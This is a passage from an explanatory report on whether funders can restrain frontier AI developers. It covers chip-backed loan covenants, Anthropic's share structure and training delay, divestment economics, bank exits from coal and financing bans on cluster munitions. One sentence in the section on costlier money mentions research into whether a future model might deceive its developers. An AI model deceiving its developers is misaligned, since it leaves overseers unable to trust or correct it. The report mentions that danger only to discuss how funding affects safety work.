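Another CoreWeave loan, for $2.6 billion in August 2026, shows the kind of covenant that lenders rely on most. The borrower must keep its debt-service coverage ratio at 1.35 or higher once the period for drawing money has ended, according to The Energy Mag's *CoreWeave Closes $2.6 Billion AI Loan at Wider Spread* (2026). The ratio is

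debt-service coverage = cash available to pay debts ÷ debt payments due.

Suppose a borrower owes $100 million over some period and has $160 million available to pay it, a ratio of 1.6. If a customer leaves and available cash falls to $130 million, the ratio drops to 1.3, which breaks the covenant even though the borrower can still make every payment. Lenders can then negotiate while there is still money to protect. CoreWeave has also guaranteed the loan, and the lenders have a claim on almost everything the borrower owns.

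The interest rate on a loan depends partly on who the borrower's customer is. In March 2026 CoreWeave borrowed $8.5 billion against chips and a customer contract. Bloomberg Law's *CoreWeave Raises $8.5 Billion GPU Loan Backed by Meta Deal* (2026) reports that the customer was Meta, with contracts worth at least $19 billion. Lenders charged 2.25 percentage points above a standard market rate on that loan, compared with 4.5 points on the May loan and 5.5 points on the August loan, evidently because they placed great value on Meta's promise to pay. According to CoreWeave's announcement, the March lenders also held back part of the money, letting it borrow about $7.5 billion at first and the rest once the equipment was running steadily.

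The lenders have no contractual control over what the customer does with the chips. In a CoreWeave loan agreement reproduced by Boardroom Alpha, the financed service is "bare metal" computing for OpenAI, meaning OpenAI rents whole machines and runs its own software on them. CoreWeave's lenders care whether OpenAI pays the rent, so they would have no complaint if it stopped a training run for safety reasons but kept paying. If it stopped paying, the covenants would push CoreWeave to find another customer quickly. CoreWeave can re-lease the capacity financed by the August loan to new customers when the first contracts end, subject to criteria in the loan agreement. If a developer gave up its chips, a competitor would probably use them.

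Loan contracts commonly require borrowers to obey the law and keep their permits. If a government made safety tests compulsory for operators of large data centres, an operator that broke the rule could therefore face financial consequences from its lender as well as legal ones.

### The chips that Anthropic leases

In June 2026 the investment firm Apollo, together with Blackstone and several banks, led a $35 billion financing of chips for Anthropic. Apollo (2026) described it as the largest private financing ever. The money pays for more than one gigawatt of computing capacity to train and run models.

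A company set up for the deal buys the Broadcom chips and leases them to Anthropic. Quartz (2026), citing Bloomberg, gives the terms of the debt. Investors bought $6 billion of the safest notes, which pay one percentage point more than US government bonds, and $24 billion of a second class, which pays 5.75%. If Anthropic stopped paying rent and the chips sold for too little, Broadcom would have to cover whatever holders of these two classes were still owed. A third class of $4.5 billion has no such guarantee and pays 8.5%.

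Broadcom guarantees 87% of the debt, so most of the lenders have more reason to watch Broadcom than Anthropic. The holders of the riskiest notes have more reason to watch Anthropic, and they receive an extra 2.75 percentage points a year for the risk. Broadcom has the most to lose if Anthropic fails, but it also earns money when Anthropic takes more chips. Broadcom's finance chief, Amie Thuener, told analysts that the company was helping two leading AI labs "bridge the gap" between their cash flow and their upfront investments, SiliconANGLE reports.

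Apollo advertised the money as "committed, certain capital across a multi-year draw schedule". The schedule spreads the payments over time, but it is meant to assure Anthropic that the money will arrive. A funder seeking to shape Anthropic's conduct would want some of the money to remain in doubt. None of the terms that Apollo or Quartz describes concerns the safety of Anthropic's models.

Fixed payments can still affect how a developer weighs a delay. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that slow growth could raise the risk of default under its financing agreements, because its revenue depends on how much customers use its models while many of its infrastructure costs are fixed, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*. Its agreements to rent computing power from SpaceX's AI business will together cost about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity has been delivered,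 which Anthropic expects in December 2026. Leaving that capacity idle for six weeks would waste about $4.3 billion. But if Anthropic postponed a training run, it would probably use the chips to serve customers or run smaller experiments, so the delay should cost much less. The payments therefore discourage stopping all use of the chips far more than switching them to other work.

### Financial regulation as an indirect brake

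Financial regulators could reduce funding for AI without intending to influence AI. Under international standards, a bank may generally lend no more than 25% of its core capital to one borrower or connected group, so a bank with $200 billion of core capital could lend up to $50 billion to a single developer. But the limit applies to each bank separately, so a developer can borrow from many banks, and private credit funds face no equivalent limit.

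Insurers provide a growing share of the money. Apollo owns Athene, which sells retirement annuities and needs long-term investments to back them. CoreWeave's May contract requires credit ratings from an agency recognised by the association of American insurance regulators, which suggests the parties expected insurers to be among the lenders. Regulators decide how much of its own capital an insurer must hold against each investment, so they could make chip-backed debt less attractive by raising the requirement for it.

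A moderate increase in insurers' capital charges would have little effect on a large developer. If an insurer had to hold an extra $6 of shareholders' capital for every $100 it lent, and shareholders expected a 12% return where other funding costs 5%, the loan would cost the insurer another 42 cents a year per $100. A borrower with $24 billion of debt would pay about $100 million more each year if insurers passed on the whole cost. That is roughly half a day's revenue for Anthropic, which took in about $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Regulators would need to impose far higher charges, or an outright cap, to change what a developer of that size could build.

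The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators from the largest economies, has pointed to private credit's growing links with banks and insurers, and to data gaps that make those links hard to measure. These findings support closer supervision to prevent a financial crisis, but they aren't evidence about whether AI is dangerous. If lenders were sound and loans well secured, regulators would have no reason under prudential rules to stop even a reckless developer.

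The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, has proposed limiting pension funds' exposure to AI. The argument for protecting savers is fairly strong, since most of them never chose to invest their retirement savings in data centres. Whether the proposal would slow AI development depends on how much money pension funds supply and who would replace them. American policy moved in the opposite direction in August 2025, when President Trump ordered officials to make it easier for workplace retirement accounts to hold private investments.

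Stock indexes make a pension limit harder to design. Anthropic joined global MSCI indexes at the close of trading on 30 November 2026, according to *Anthropic Aktie Prognose* (2026), a German stock-market article. Funds that copy those indexes have to buy its shares. Many pension savers therefore became part-owners of Anthropic within two weeks of its listing, although nobody had assessed the company on their behalf.

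### Votes, promises and small stakes

Shareholders in listed companies can propose resolutions at annual meetings. These are usually advisory, so the board may ignore them even if they pass. Several early resolutions on AI won considerable support.

| Company | Meeting | Request | Votes in favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | December 2023 | Report on risks from AI-generated misinformation | 21% |
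| Apple | February 2024 | Report on its use of AI and its ethical guidelines | 37.5% |
| Amazon | May 2024 | A board committee on AI | 10% |
| Meta | May 2024 | Report on risks from AI-generated misinformation | 17% |
| Netflix | June 2024 | Report on its use of AI and its ethical guidelines | 43% |

The result at Meta understates outside support. Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, controls about 61% of the votes, enough to defeat the resolution alone, so 17% of the total implies that around half of the other votes cast favoured it. Support was highest for requests that would cost the company little, mainly requests for reports. None of the five resolutions asked a company to delay a model or limit a training run, so these results do not show that 43% of shareholders would vote for such a restriction.

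The pension funds, universities and foundations that invest in venture funds as limited partners can negotiate side letters. These private agreements might require a fund to report on AI risks or excuse the investor from certain deals. Investors have to negotiate them before committing money, because they usually cannot withdraw it for about ten years. The most successful funds have more willing investors than they need, so they can turn away those that demand such terms. Public efforts have mostly been voluntary. In November 2023, about 35 venture firms endorsed responsible AI commitments drafted by the nonprofit Responsible Innovation Labs, with no penalty for firms that ignored them.

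A foundation can also buy a stake in a developer. The Ford Foundation did so in 2024, when the bankruptcy estate of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX sold its stake in Anthropic, roughly 8% of the company according to Augment, to institutional buyers. The estate sold about two-thirds of the stake for $884 million and the rest a few months later for about $450 million. The Ford Foundation bought a small part. There is no public evidence that its purchase changed any decision at Anthropic, and its holding was too small to win a contested vote.

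Under Delaware law, even shareholders with a small stake in a listed public benefit corporation may be able to sue its directors for failing to balance profit against the public interest. Together, they must own at least 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. Many foundations could afford $2 million of Anthropic shares. Winning would be hard because the law protects directors who made an informed decision without a conflict of interest, unless no sensible person could have approved it. A lawsuit might still reveal internal documents.

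### How Anthropic limits its own investors

Anthropic designed its share structure so that investors could not easily force it to put profit first. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed on 26 October, describes five classes of shares. The public can buy Class A shares, which carry one vote each. Strategic business partners mainly hold Class N shares, which generally carry no vote.

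The Long-Term Benefit Trust holds a special share that lets it elect and remove a majority of the board. Its trustees are supposed to have no financial interest in the company. The seven co-founders control another special share through a company of their own. That share carries 50.1% of the votes on general matters, including the election of the remaining directors. Neither special share entitles its holder to any profit.

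Anthropic's public shareholders together hold 49.9% of the votes, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, so they cannot outvote the founders' single share. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) describes them as having "zero voice" in how the company is run. A hostile investor could not gain control even by buying every share on the market.

This arrangement protects management from shareholders whether management is cautious or careless. The trust is supposed to provide the missing check, but it cannot dismiss the chief executive directly and has to act through the directors it appoints, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains. thezvi concludes from the prospectus that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, and that its members look better suited to ordinary corporate governance than to AI safety. The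 board also has a safety and risk committee, made up of the chief executive of the drug company Novartis and a former White House official, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026).

The founders have their own financial reasons to care about the share price, even when they are shielded from outside investors. The prospectus lists about 1.7 billion Class A shares for the seven of them, including certain options. At the closing price of $106.45 on 30 November, those were worth about $181 billion. The founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, which should weaken this motive, though they may also care about how much they can donate.

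The investors who bought into the listing did not insist on caution either. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that nearly a third of the prospectus describes risks, including catastrophic ones. David Hsu, a professor at the Wharton School, told CBS that Anthropic was "asking investors to fund a race to more autonomous AI" while admitting that capability could outpace safety. Investors still bought more shares than Anthropic had first planned to sell. Disclosing a danger does not oblige a company to reduce it, and makes it harder for shareholders to complain later that nobody warned them.

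### When Anthropic slowed down, its shares rose

On 30 November 2026, eleven days after Anthropic went public, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would delay the main training of its next model from November to January, or later if its safety work had not progressed enough. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* puts the delay at six weeks or more. Amodei called this substantial because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic also paused the general release of new advanced models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

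Some of the measures had visible drawbacks. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security and monitoring, and was now moving more than 100 others, including senior team leaders. Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days before using a newly trained model to help build the next one. Amodei wrote that the setback in launching models had led to "costly delays".

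Anthropic's shares nevertheless rose 15.9% that day. Its market value increased by about $190 billion, to $1.42 trillion, according to *Anthropic Aktie Prognose*. Nolan (2026) notes in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that the AI safety community was increasingly criticizing the company at the time, so investors seem to have received the news better than some of Anthropic's former allies did.

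It is tempting to conclude that investors reward restraint, but the increase is too large for the delay to explain. A rough calculation shows why. If Anthropic was worth $1.23 trillion before the announcement and investors expect a 10% annual return, postponing all of its future profits by six weeks would reduce its value by

$1.23 trillion × (1 − 1.10^(−6/52)) ≈ $13 billion,

or about 1%. A six-week delay to one model should cost less than that, unless a competitor uses the time to take customers. Either way, a loss of 1% would be invisible in a share that had ranged from $73.85 to $108.99 since its listing.

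Investors had other reasons to buy on the same day. Index funds had to buy shares because of the MSCI inclusion. There was speculation that November revenue had beaten expectations, and there were reports of a coming announcement about encryption. The price had also risen on the two previous trading days, after falling to its low on 25 November.

Along with the delay, Amodei's essay included calls for mandatory testing and for rules that would slow the whole industry. These measures might help an established developer by holding back its rivals. Investors may also have thought that better security made a costly accident less likely. Caution would be profitable under either explanation, but a company that slowed down alone would be rewarded only under the second.

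The timing also matters because Anthropic had just collected its record proceeds from the listing, and shareholders could not take that money back. A month earlier, thezvi had read the prospectus as a sign that Anthropic would not slow down on its own and was playing down its willingness to pay for safety. Anthropic then slowed down on its own for a limited period. It had warned investors in the prospectus that its public purpose might lead it to delay or abandon opportunities, but they had not yet seen such a decision in practice. A developer that needed to raise money the following week would have found it harder to decide to slow down.

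OpenAI was closer to that position. On 28 September 2026 it halted the rollout of its GPT-6.1 Astra model over safety concerns raised by its researchers, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. It had no listed shares, but it was raising money that autumn and had to accept a lower valuation than it wanted. The reported reasons for the lower valuation concerned data centres, though unstated doubts about a delayed product could also have contributed. That valuation was still almost 50% above the one in March, and investors put in about $11 billion within weeks of the halt.

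## Refusing to invest: what divestment does to a technology

Some investors who object to a company's product sell its shares or refuse to buy them, rather than bargain with the company. This is called divestment, and campaigners have used it against apartheid South Africa, tobacco and fossil fuels. Selling a share takes no money from the company, which was paid when it first issued the share. Divestment can therefore slow a technology only indirectly, mainly by making it more expensive for the company to raise money later.

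### From a sold share to a cancelled project

When some investors refuse to hold a company's shares, others have to hold more of them. Those other investors already own as much as they want at the current price, so the price must fall before they will buy more. Suppose a share pays $8 a year and costs $100, a return of 8%. If the price falls to $80, the same $8 is a return of 10%. The company must now offer 10% to sell new shares, so its cost of capital, the yearly return it must offer to raise money, has risen.

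A company usually builds a project only if it expects to earn more than its cost of capital. If that cost is 8%, it would build both a factory expected to return 9% and one expected to return 15%. If divestment raises the cost to 10%, it would drop the first and still build the second. Divestment therefore stops the least profitable projects first.

*The Effect of Green Investment on Corporate Behavior* (Heinkel, Kraus and Zechner, 2001) turned this reasoning into a model. Green investors refuse to own polluting companies, while other investors care only about risk and return. If a polluter pays to clean up, green investors will buy its shares and the price will rise. It does so if the rise is worth more than the clean-up costs. For example, a $10 billion company that would have to spend $500 million will not clean up if its share price is depressed by 2%, but will if it is depressed by 6%.

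*The Effect of Green Investment on Corporate Behavior* used a model with realistic numbers and found that green investors had to make up more than 20% of all investors before any polluter would clean up. It estimated that they actually held no more than 10% of invested funds.

### How much divestment raises the cost of capital

More recent estimates of the effect are very small. Berk and van Binsbergen (2025), in *The Impact of Impact Investing*, calculate it from three inputs: how much of investors' money refuses the targeted companies, how much of the market those companies make up, and how closely their shares move with the rest of the market. A textbook model of share prices combines the same inputs as

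rise in cost of capital ≈ M × k × (1 − ρ²) × θ ÷ (1 − θ).

M is the extra return that investors demand for holding shares instead of safe bonds, k is the targeted companies' share of the market, ρ is the correlation between their returns and those of other companies, and θ is the share of money held by investors who refuse to own them. This version of the formula assumes all investors dislike risk equally and the targeted shares are about as volatile as the market. The last part, θ ÷ (1 − θ), measures how much more of the targeted shares the remaining investors have to hold. The term 1 − ρ² is the part of the targeted shares' risk that investors could not take on by owning other companies.

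Berk and van Binsbergen put θ at under 2% in the United States and k at about a quarter, and find that ρ is very high. If M is 6 percentage points and ρ is 0.93, the formula gives a rise of about 0.4 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point), close to their own estimate of 0.44. An earlier interview, Stanford Graduate School of Business' *Why Divestment Doesn’t Hurt “Dirty” Companies*, reports an estimate of 0.35 basis points, or 8 using a trade group's much larger figure for socially minded money.

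The effect is small mainly because the other investors hardly mind swapping one large group of shares for another that behaves almost identically. It grows faster as more investors refuse. With the same assumptions, the formula gives 5 basis points if investors with a fifth of the money refuse, 20 if those with half do and 81 if those with four-fifths do. Berk and van Binsbergen conclude that divestment would need over 80% of the market to have a significant effect. The older model's 20% threshold is lower because it is the point at which the first polluter might clean up.

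They also found that when companies joined or left the index followed by the world's largest social index fund, their share prices and cost of capital barely changed.

Company managers seem to believe otherwise. *Counterproductive Sustainable Investing* (Hartzmark and Shue, 2023) cites a study by Gormsen and colleagues of earnings calls, which found that managers of polluting companies thought their cost of capital had risen by 2.6 percentage points relative to clean companies between 2016 and 2021. That is almost 600 times Berk and van Binsbergen's estimate. The managers may have been including other concerns, such as future carbon taxes. But a manager who believes that capital has become more expensive may cancel a project even if the belief is wrong, so estimates based on share prices alone could understate the effect of divestment.

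### What dearer money would cost an AI data centre

Suppose a developer raises $30 billion for a data centre and expects it to bring in $12 billion a year. Assume too that any rise in the cost of capital applies to the whole $30 billion.

| Rise in the cost of capital | Extra cost per year | Share of expected revenue |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 percentage points | $3 million | 0.025% |
| 0.1 percentage points | $30 million | 0.25% |
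| 1 percentage point | $300 million | 2.5% |

Berk and van Binsbergen's 0.44 basis points would add about $1.3 million a year, too little for any developer to notice. Even $300 million is small compared with the uncertainty about revenue, since a forecast 10% too high would cost the developer $1.2 billion. CoreWeave still borrowed in August 2026, when its loan cost a full percentage point more than the one it took out in May.

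A cost increase matters more to a project that is barely profitable. If the data centre's yearly costs were $11.5 billion, an extra $300 million would take away three-fifths of its profit, and a cautious board might cancel it. A rise of one percentage point could stop some such data centres, but the formula suggests that shareholders would have to divest on an enormous scale to cause that rise.

### Banks that stopped lending to coal

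Refusing a loan can do more damage than selling a share, because the borrower has to find new money. In *Measurement and Effects of Bank Exit Policies*, Green and Vallee (2024) studied what happened when banks announced limits on their business with the coal industry. From a list of 935 coal companies, they found loan and bond records for 486, covering 2005 to 2021. They also identified 82 banks with coal policies. Banks that adopted such policies had previously provided about 60% of the industry's debt.

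The policies varied a lot. The Japanese bank MUFG refused to finance new coal power plants and mines that remove mountaintops. Barclays also refused to finance expansions, and planned to drop whole companies if coal provided more than a set share of their revenue, with the limit falling from 50% in 2020 to 10% in 2030. Green and Vallee scored each policy from 0 to 1 by the share of typical coal deals it would forbid. At full strength, MUFG's policy scored 0.14 and Barclays' scored 0.93.

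They then measured each company's exposure using the banks it had relied on before the policies existed. A company that had raised half its debt through each of these two banks would have an exposure of

0.5 × 0.14 + 0.5 × 0.93 ≈ 0.54.

A company with one standard deviation more exposure, a typical difference between companies, raised about 20% less debt each year. Green and Vallee found little sign that companies replaced the money by borrowing from other banks or selling shares. After 2015, a coal power plant whose owner had one standard deviation more exposure was 41% more likely to close in a given year. Before 2015, when few policies were in force, exposure did not predict closures.

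Coal was declining anyway, so companies may have wanted fewer loans. To account for this, Green and Vallee compared banks that dealt with the same company in the same year. Banks with stricter policies provided less financing, which a fall in the company's own demand for loans would not explain. They also compared companies within the same country, so national energy policy cannot easily explain the result. However, their estimate depends heavily on a few lenders, as five banks account for 88% of its weight.

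Bank credit is harder to replace. A bank that has lent to a company for years knows its managers, contracts and mines. A new bank has to learn all this before it can price a loan, whereas a share buyer can read the published accounts and buy within seconds. Many lenders also work only in certain regions or on certain kinds of project, and coal plants are so expensive that several banks usually have to share the financing.

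The effect also depends on how many banks refuse to lend. Green and Vallee contrast their result with Sachdeva and colleagues' study of Operation Choke Point, in which the US Justice Department pressed banks to drop certain controversial businesses. Only a few banks were involved, and the businesses found other lenders.

Green and Vallee first estimated that the coal policies had prevented about one gigaton of greenhouse gas emissions from 2015 to 2021, without counting emissions from the power sources that replaced coal. The journal version of *Measurement and Effects of Bank Exit Policies* gives 0.62 gigatons for energy production. Meanwhile, world coal production kept growing. According to Stand.earth's *Three Years After Glasgow* (2025), a summary of research by campaign groups, commercial banks still provided the coal industry with over $385 billion in the three years before July 2025.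 The banks seem to have hurt the companies that depended on them without shrinking the industry as a whole.

Like coal plants, AI data centres are expensive and increasingly funded by debt. If banks pulled back, a company like CoreWeave, which borrows against its chips, would therefore probably suffer far more than Microsoft, which can pay from its own earnings. A separate question is how many funders would have to refuse before frontier AI slowed down.

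### When dearer money makes a company worse

Making money more expensive could also change which projects a company chooses. Hartzmark and Shue argue that it pushes polluting companies towards dirtier projects, because cleaner ones take longer to pay off. They value a project as

value = C ÷ (r − g),

where C is next year's cash, r is the cost of capital and g is how fast the cash grows. Suppose a cement maker can keep running an old kiln that earns $10 million every year, or install a cleaner one that earns $5 million next year and 5% more each year after that. At a cost of capital of 10%, each is worth $100 million. At 11%, the old kiln is worth $91 million and the clean one only $83 million, so the company keeps the old kiln.

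Hartzmark and Shue's data on companies from 2002 to 2020 fit this reasoning. When raising money became more expensive or a company neared financial distress, the dirtiest fifth of companies emitted more per dollar of revenue. Emissions from the cleanest fifth, mostly insurers, banks and healthcare companies, hardly changed, since these companies had little pollution to add or remove. To check that pollution was not causing the financial trouble, Hartzmark and Shue looked at how each company reacted when the rest of its industry did badly.

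Divestment could still help if companies expected cutting emissions to lower their financing costs. But sustainable funds mostly rewarded percentage cuts, which favour companies that already emit very little. The dirtiest companies emit on average 261 times as much per dollar of revenue as the cleanest, so a 1% cut by a dirty company prevents more emissions than a 100% cut by a clean one with the same revenue.

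This result can be consistent with the coal study, where plants closed and emissions fell, because Hartzmark and Shue measure emissions per dollar of revenue, which can rise while a shrinking company emits less in total. They accept that a large enough rise in the cost of capital would drive polluters out of business. In a 2024 revision, they wrote that the effect they found does not necessarily make the whole strategy counterproductive.

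An AI developer short of money would face a similar choice over safety work. Some of that work, such as preventing a model from leaking customers' data, helps to sell the model this year. Research into whether a much more capable future model might deceive its developers may never earn anything, so a higher cost of capital makes it less attractive. Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's team for controlling such future systems, resigned in May 2024 and said that the team had struggled to get computing power. This is one researcher's account, and OpenAI had no trouble attracting investors at the time, but it suggests that long-term safety research can lose out when a resource is scarce.

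On the other hand, cutting safety research would not save much, because a frontier developer spends most of its money on computing. A developer in serious financial trouble would have to train smaller models or rent fewer chips, which could reduce the danger even if the developer also did less testing. Mild financial pressure may therefore be the worst case, because it could lead a developer to drop safety research that is slow to make money, without forcing it to slow its training.

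### Selling the shares or staying to vote

An investor who sells shares also gives up a vote, usually to someone who cares less about the problem. *Exit versus Voice* (Broccardo, Hart and Zingales, 2022) compares selling with voting in a model where a company can pay a fixed cost to stop doing harm.

Suppose stopping the harm would cost a company $100 million and spare other people $300 million of damage. A shareholder who owns a millionth of the company would lose $100. If she cares about strangers even a thousandth as much as about herself, she counts the net benefit of $200 million as worth $200,000 to her, and votes to stop the harm. In general, a shareholder who owns a fraction s of the company and gives other people's welfare a weight of λ votes for the change if

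s × d < λ × (h − d),

where d is the cost of the change and h is the harm it prevents. Most investors own a tiny fraction of any one company, so even slight concern for others is enough. If a majority feel it, they vote for the best outcome for society.

Selling requires much more of investors than voting does. An investor who sells bears a private cost, and selfish investors buy some of the cheaper shares, which weakens the effect. In the model, nobody divests unless the most socially responsible investors are willing to bear most of the clean-up cost themselves. Divestment can also push a company to spend more on stopping a harm than the harm costs society. It works better than voting when most shareholders are purely selfish, since they would win any vote, while selling at least lowers the share price.

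The case for voting depends on assumptions that fit AI companies poorly. In the model, the vote is binding, but most shareholder resolutions are advisory. Mark Zuckerberg can also outvote all of Meta's other shareholders, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, rather than ordinary shareholders, elects most of Anthropic's board. In the model, everyone also knows how large the harm is. Shareholders in an AI developer disagree about this, so even those who care a great deal about other people might vote against a pause.

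Evidence on investors who keep their shares is mixed. *Influence without Activism* finds that companies cut their greenhouse gas emissions when environmentally minded public pension funds owned more of their shares, although the funds did not file more proposals or vote against more directors. Managers may have tried to please their owners. But Heath, Macciocchi and colleagues (2023) find that socially responsible funds choose companies that already behave well, do not significantly change them and rarely use shareholder proposals. The pension funds' result suggests that keeping shares can change how companies behave, though funds that buy only well-behaved companies have little to improve.

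Berk and van Binsbergen recommend either buying enough shares to influence a company's leadership or paying for useful projects that would otherwise lose money. For AI, a foundation could fund long-term safety research that neither a developer nor profit-seeking investors would pay for. If it instead refused to fund a profitable data centre, other investors could take its place.

### National bans on financing cluster munitions

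A government can fix one weakness of divestment by requiring all the country's banks and funds to refuse to invest. Several have done this for cluster munitions, which scatter small bomblets over a wide area. Many bomblets fail to explode at first and kill civilians later. The 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions bans its members from making or using these weapons and from helping others to do so. It does not mention investment, and members disagree about whether financing a producer counts as help.

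Belgium banned its banks from financing producers of cluster munitions in 2007, before the treaty against those weapons existed. About ten other countries, including Ireland, Italy, the Netherlands, New Zealand and Switzerland, have since passed explicit bans. The laws have gaps. Belgium's, for example, exempts index funds and lets banks finance a producer's unrelated projects, which can free the producer's own money for weapons.

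PAX, a Dutch peace organisation, counted 166 financial institutions with about $31 billion invested in six producers in 2017. A year later it counted 88, with about $9 billion invested in seven producers. Much of the fall came from the removal of two American companies, Textron and Orbital ATK, from the list of producers, rather than from investors withdrawing. The totals also include money invested in everything else these companies make.

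Some producers did stop making cluster munitions. Singapore's ST Engineering said in 2015 that it no longer made them. Textron announced in 2016 that it would end production, citing weak orders and the difficulty of getting American approval for exports. These reasons suggest that it stopped more because it lost customers than because it lost investors. The Israeli company Elbit bought a producer in 2018 and said it would discontinue that company's cluster munitions.

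South Korea's Hanwha offers clearer evidence that investors mattered. In 2020 it spun off its cluster-munition operations into a separate company, and Korean press reports linked the decision to foreign investors' objections. Hanwha became acceptable to more investors, but the cluster-munition business continued under another name.

The bans had little effect on producers that answer to governments, because a state that wants cluster munitions can pay for them from its own budget. Russia, China and the United States never joined the treaty, and Russia has used the weapons extensively in Ukraine since 2022, including newly developed types.

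The companies that stopped making cluster munitions also had little to lose, because the weapons made up a small part of their sales and kept some investors away from the whole company. OpenAI and Anthropic could not protect the rest of their business by giving up frontier models, because almost all their revenue depends on those models.

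## Whether financial leverage could restrain frontier AI

No funder appears to have made a frontier developer slow down by withholding money, so the best evidence comes from attempts to restrain other technologies. The table compares six of them with frontier AI.

| Case | Need for the money | Who had to act | Could they see a breach? | Did they stop paying? | Substitutes | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
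| El Salvador's Bitcoin | High at first, lower later | The IMF | Yes, but not who paid for the coins | Only by delay, with two waivers | Few cheap loans | Laws changed, but the reserve grew |
| South Korea's reprocessing plant | High | The United States and Canada, with France's consent | Yes | They did not have to | Few, once France cooperated | Plant cancelled |
| Pakistan's bomb | Moderate | The United States | Largely | Not while it needed Pakistan | Other backers and parts suppliers | Bomb built |
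| Outbound rule on Chinese AI | Low for leading developers | All American investors | Partly, from developers' own figures | Yes, by law | State funds and rich parent companies | No clear slowdown |
| Virus-research pause | High | The American government | Yes at home, poorly abroad | Yes, but it exempted ten of 21 projects | Almost none | Some work stopped for years |
| Coal lending | High for companies tied to a few banks | Dozens of banks | Yes, each controls its own lending | Mostly | Few for those companies | Some plants closed, but world output grew |
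| Frontier AI | High at OpenAI, low at Anthropic for now, lowest at Microsoft and Alphabet | Dozens of investors, lenders and suppliers | Spending yes, training mostly no | None has | Many | Nobody has tried |

Financial leverage worked most clearly in South Korea and the virus laboratories, where the recipients had almost no alternative. In El Salvador and Pakistan, the funder knew about the breach but paid anyway because it had a higher priority. American investors must obey the outbound rule, but the leading Chinese developers barely need their money. Six cases are too few to rank these causes, and financial pressure may not fully explain the result in South Korea, where the United States also had soldiers.

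Coal lending looks most like frontier AI funding, because both involve many private funders paying for expensive facilities. But the banks that stopped lending to coal gave up little, because the industry was already losing business in many countries. An investor who refuses to fund a frontier AI developer gives up a share in one of the fastest-growing companies in the world.

### Which developers need the money

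OpenAI is the large developer most exposed to financial pressure. It had to settle for less than the $30 billion it sought in the autumn of 2026, though reports differ on the amount. Interfax-Ukraine reports that OpenAI completed a $15 billion round, whereas TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI lowers funding target to $20 billion amid doubts over valuation* describes it as struggling to close a $20 billion round. OpenAI has no official credit rating, which makes cheap loans hard to get. At its third-quarter rate of loss, excluding pay in shares, $20 billion would last about five and a half months. But OpenAI may still have much of the $122 billion it raised in March, and it forecasts that revenue will triple to $105 billion in 2027, so its need for new funding could shrink quickly.

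Anthropic has much less need for new funding. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion* (2026) reports that its listing and private share sale raised about $119.5 billion before expenses. Prothom Alo's *Anthropic valued at $1.5 trillion as IPO raises record $81 billion* puts its third-quarter operating loss at only $567 million. Its computing commitments due within a year are a larger burden, at roughly $70 billion, but its sales were running at $81 billion a year by the end of October.

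A bank with no direct leverage over Anthropic could still affect it by refusing to lend to its suppliers. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that the firms providing its computing power rely on outside finance to buy chips and build capacity. Without that finance, the capacity might arrive late, cost more or never arrive. To get a safety test in return for lending, however, the bank would have to make the supplier impose the same condition on Anthropic, and a supplier in financial difficulty is badly placed to do that.

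### How many funders would have to refuse

When one lender holds the only affordable loan, its refusal settles the matter. A developer with many possible funders can lose some and still raise everything it needs. Let K be the amount it needs, W the total that willing funders would supply, and r the share of W controlled by funders who refuse. The developer falls short only if

(1 − r) × W < K,

which means that r must exceed 1 − K/W.

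Anthropic (2026) raised $65 billion in May. Nobody has published how much funders were willing to supply, but if the total was $130 billion, a boycott would have had to withhold more than half of it (1 − 65/130) to leave the round short. If funders with 40% of the money had refused, the remaining $78 billion would still have filled the round, whereas a refusal by funders with 60% would have left $52 billion, which is $13 billion too little.

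The threshold depends heavily on W. If willing funders would supply $70 billion, a boycott of just over 7% would leave the developer short of money, but if they would supply $650 billion, the boycott would have to exceed 90%. A boycott below the threshold may still lower the price the developer gets for its shares, but it does not reduce what the developer can build.

The effect of a refusal to invest depends on how much money is withheld, not on how many investors withhold it. Fortune (2026) lists four lead investors and six co-leaders in Anthropic's May round, and $15 billion of the total came from earlier commitments by hyperscalers. Even if the hyperscalers had withheld all of that money, the loss would have been less than 12% of the assumed $130 billion. OpenAI's March round was far more concentrated. Three companies supplied nine-tenths of it and could have blocked it unless others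 had stepped in.

Newcomers often do step in. Suppose they replace a fraction f of whatever the boycotters withhold. The threshold becomes

r > (1 − K/W) ÷ (1 − f).

In the $65 billion example, if new funders replace a quarter of the withheld money, funders accounting for two-thirds of the original total have to refuse to bring the developer's funding down to the amount it needs. If new funders replace half, even a complete boycott by the original funders leaves the developer with exactly that amount.

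For a hyperscaler that pays for everything from its own earnings, K is zero and the threshold is 100%, which no boycott can exceed. Some hyperscalers now also borrow. If bond buyers refused to lend to them, that could slow construction but not training in the data centres these companies already own.

### Why each funder gains by breaking ranks

If the $130 billion belonged to twenty funders with $6.5 billion each and eleven refused to invest, the other nine would supply $58.5 billion, leaving the developer exactly one funder short. The developer would then have a strong incentive to offer one of the eleven a discount. At 20% off, $6.5 billion would buy shares worth about $8.1 billion, an immediate paper profit of $1.6 billion. If one funder accepted, the round would go ahead, and the other ten would have given up their profits without stopping it.

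Adding a twelfth funder to the boycott provides a margin of safety, but also weakens each funder's sense of responsibility because the boycott can now survive one defection. A fund manager can invest for the profit and assume the others will keep refusing, and every other manager can reason the same way.

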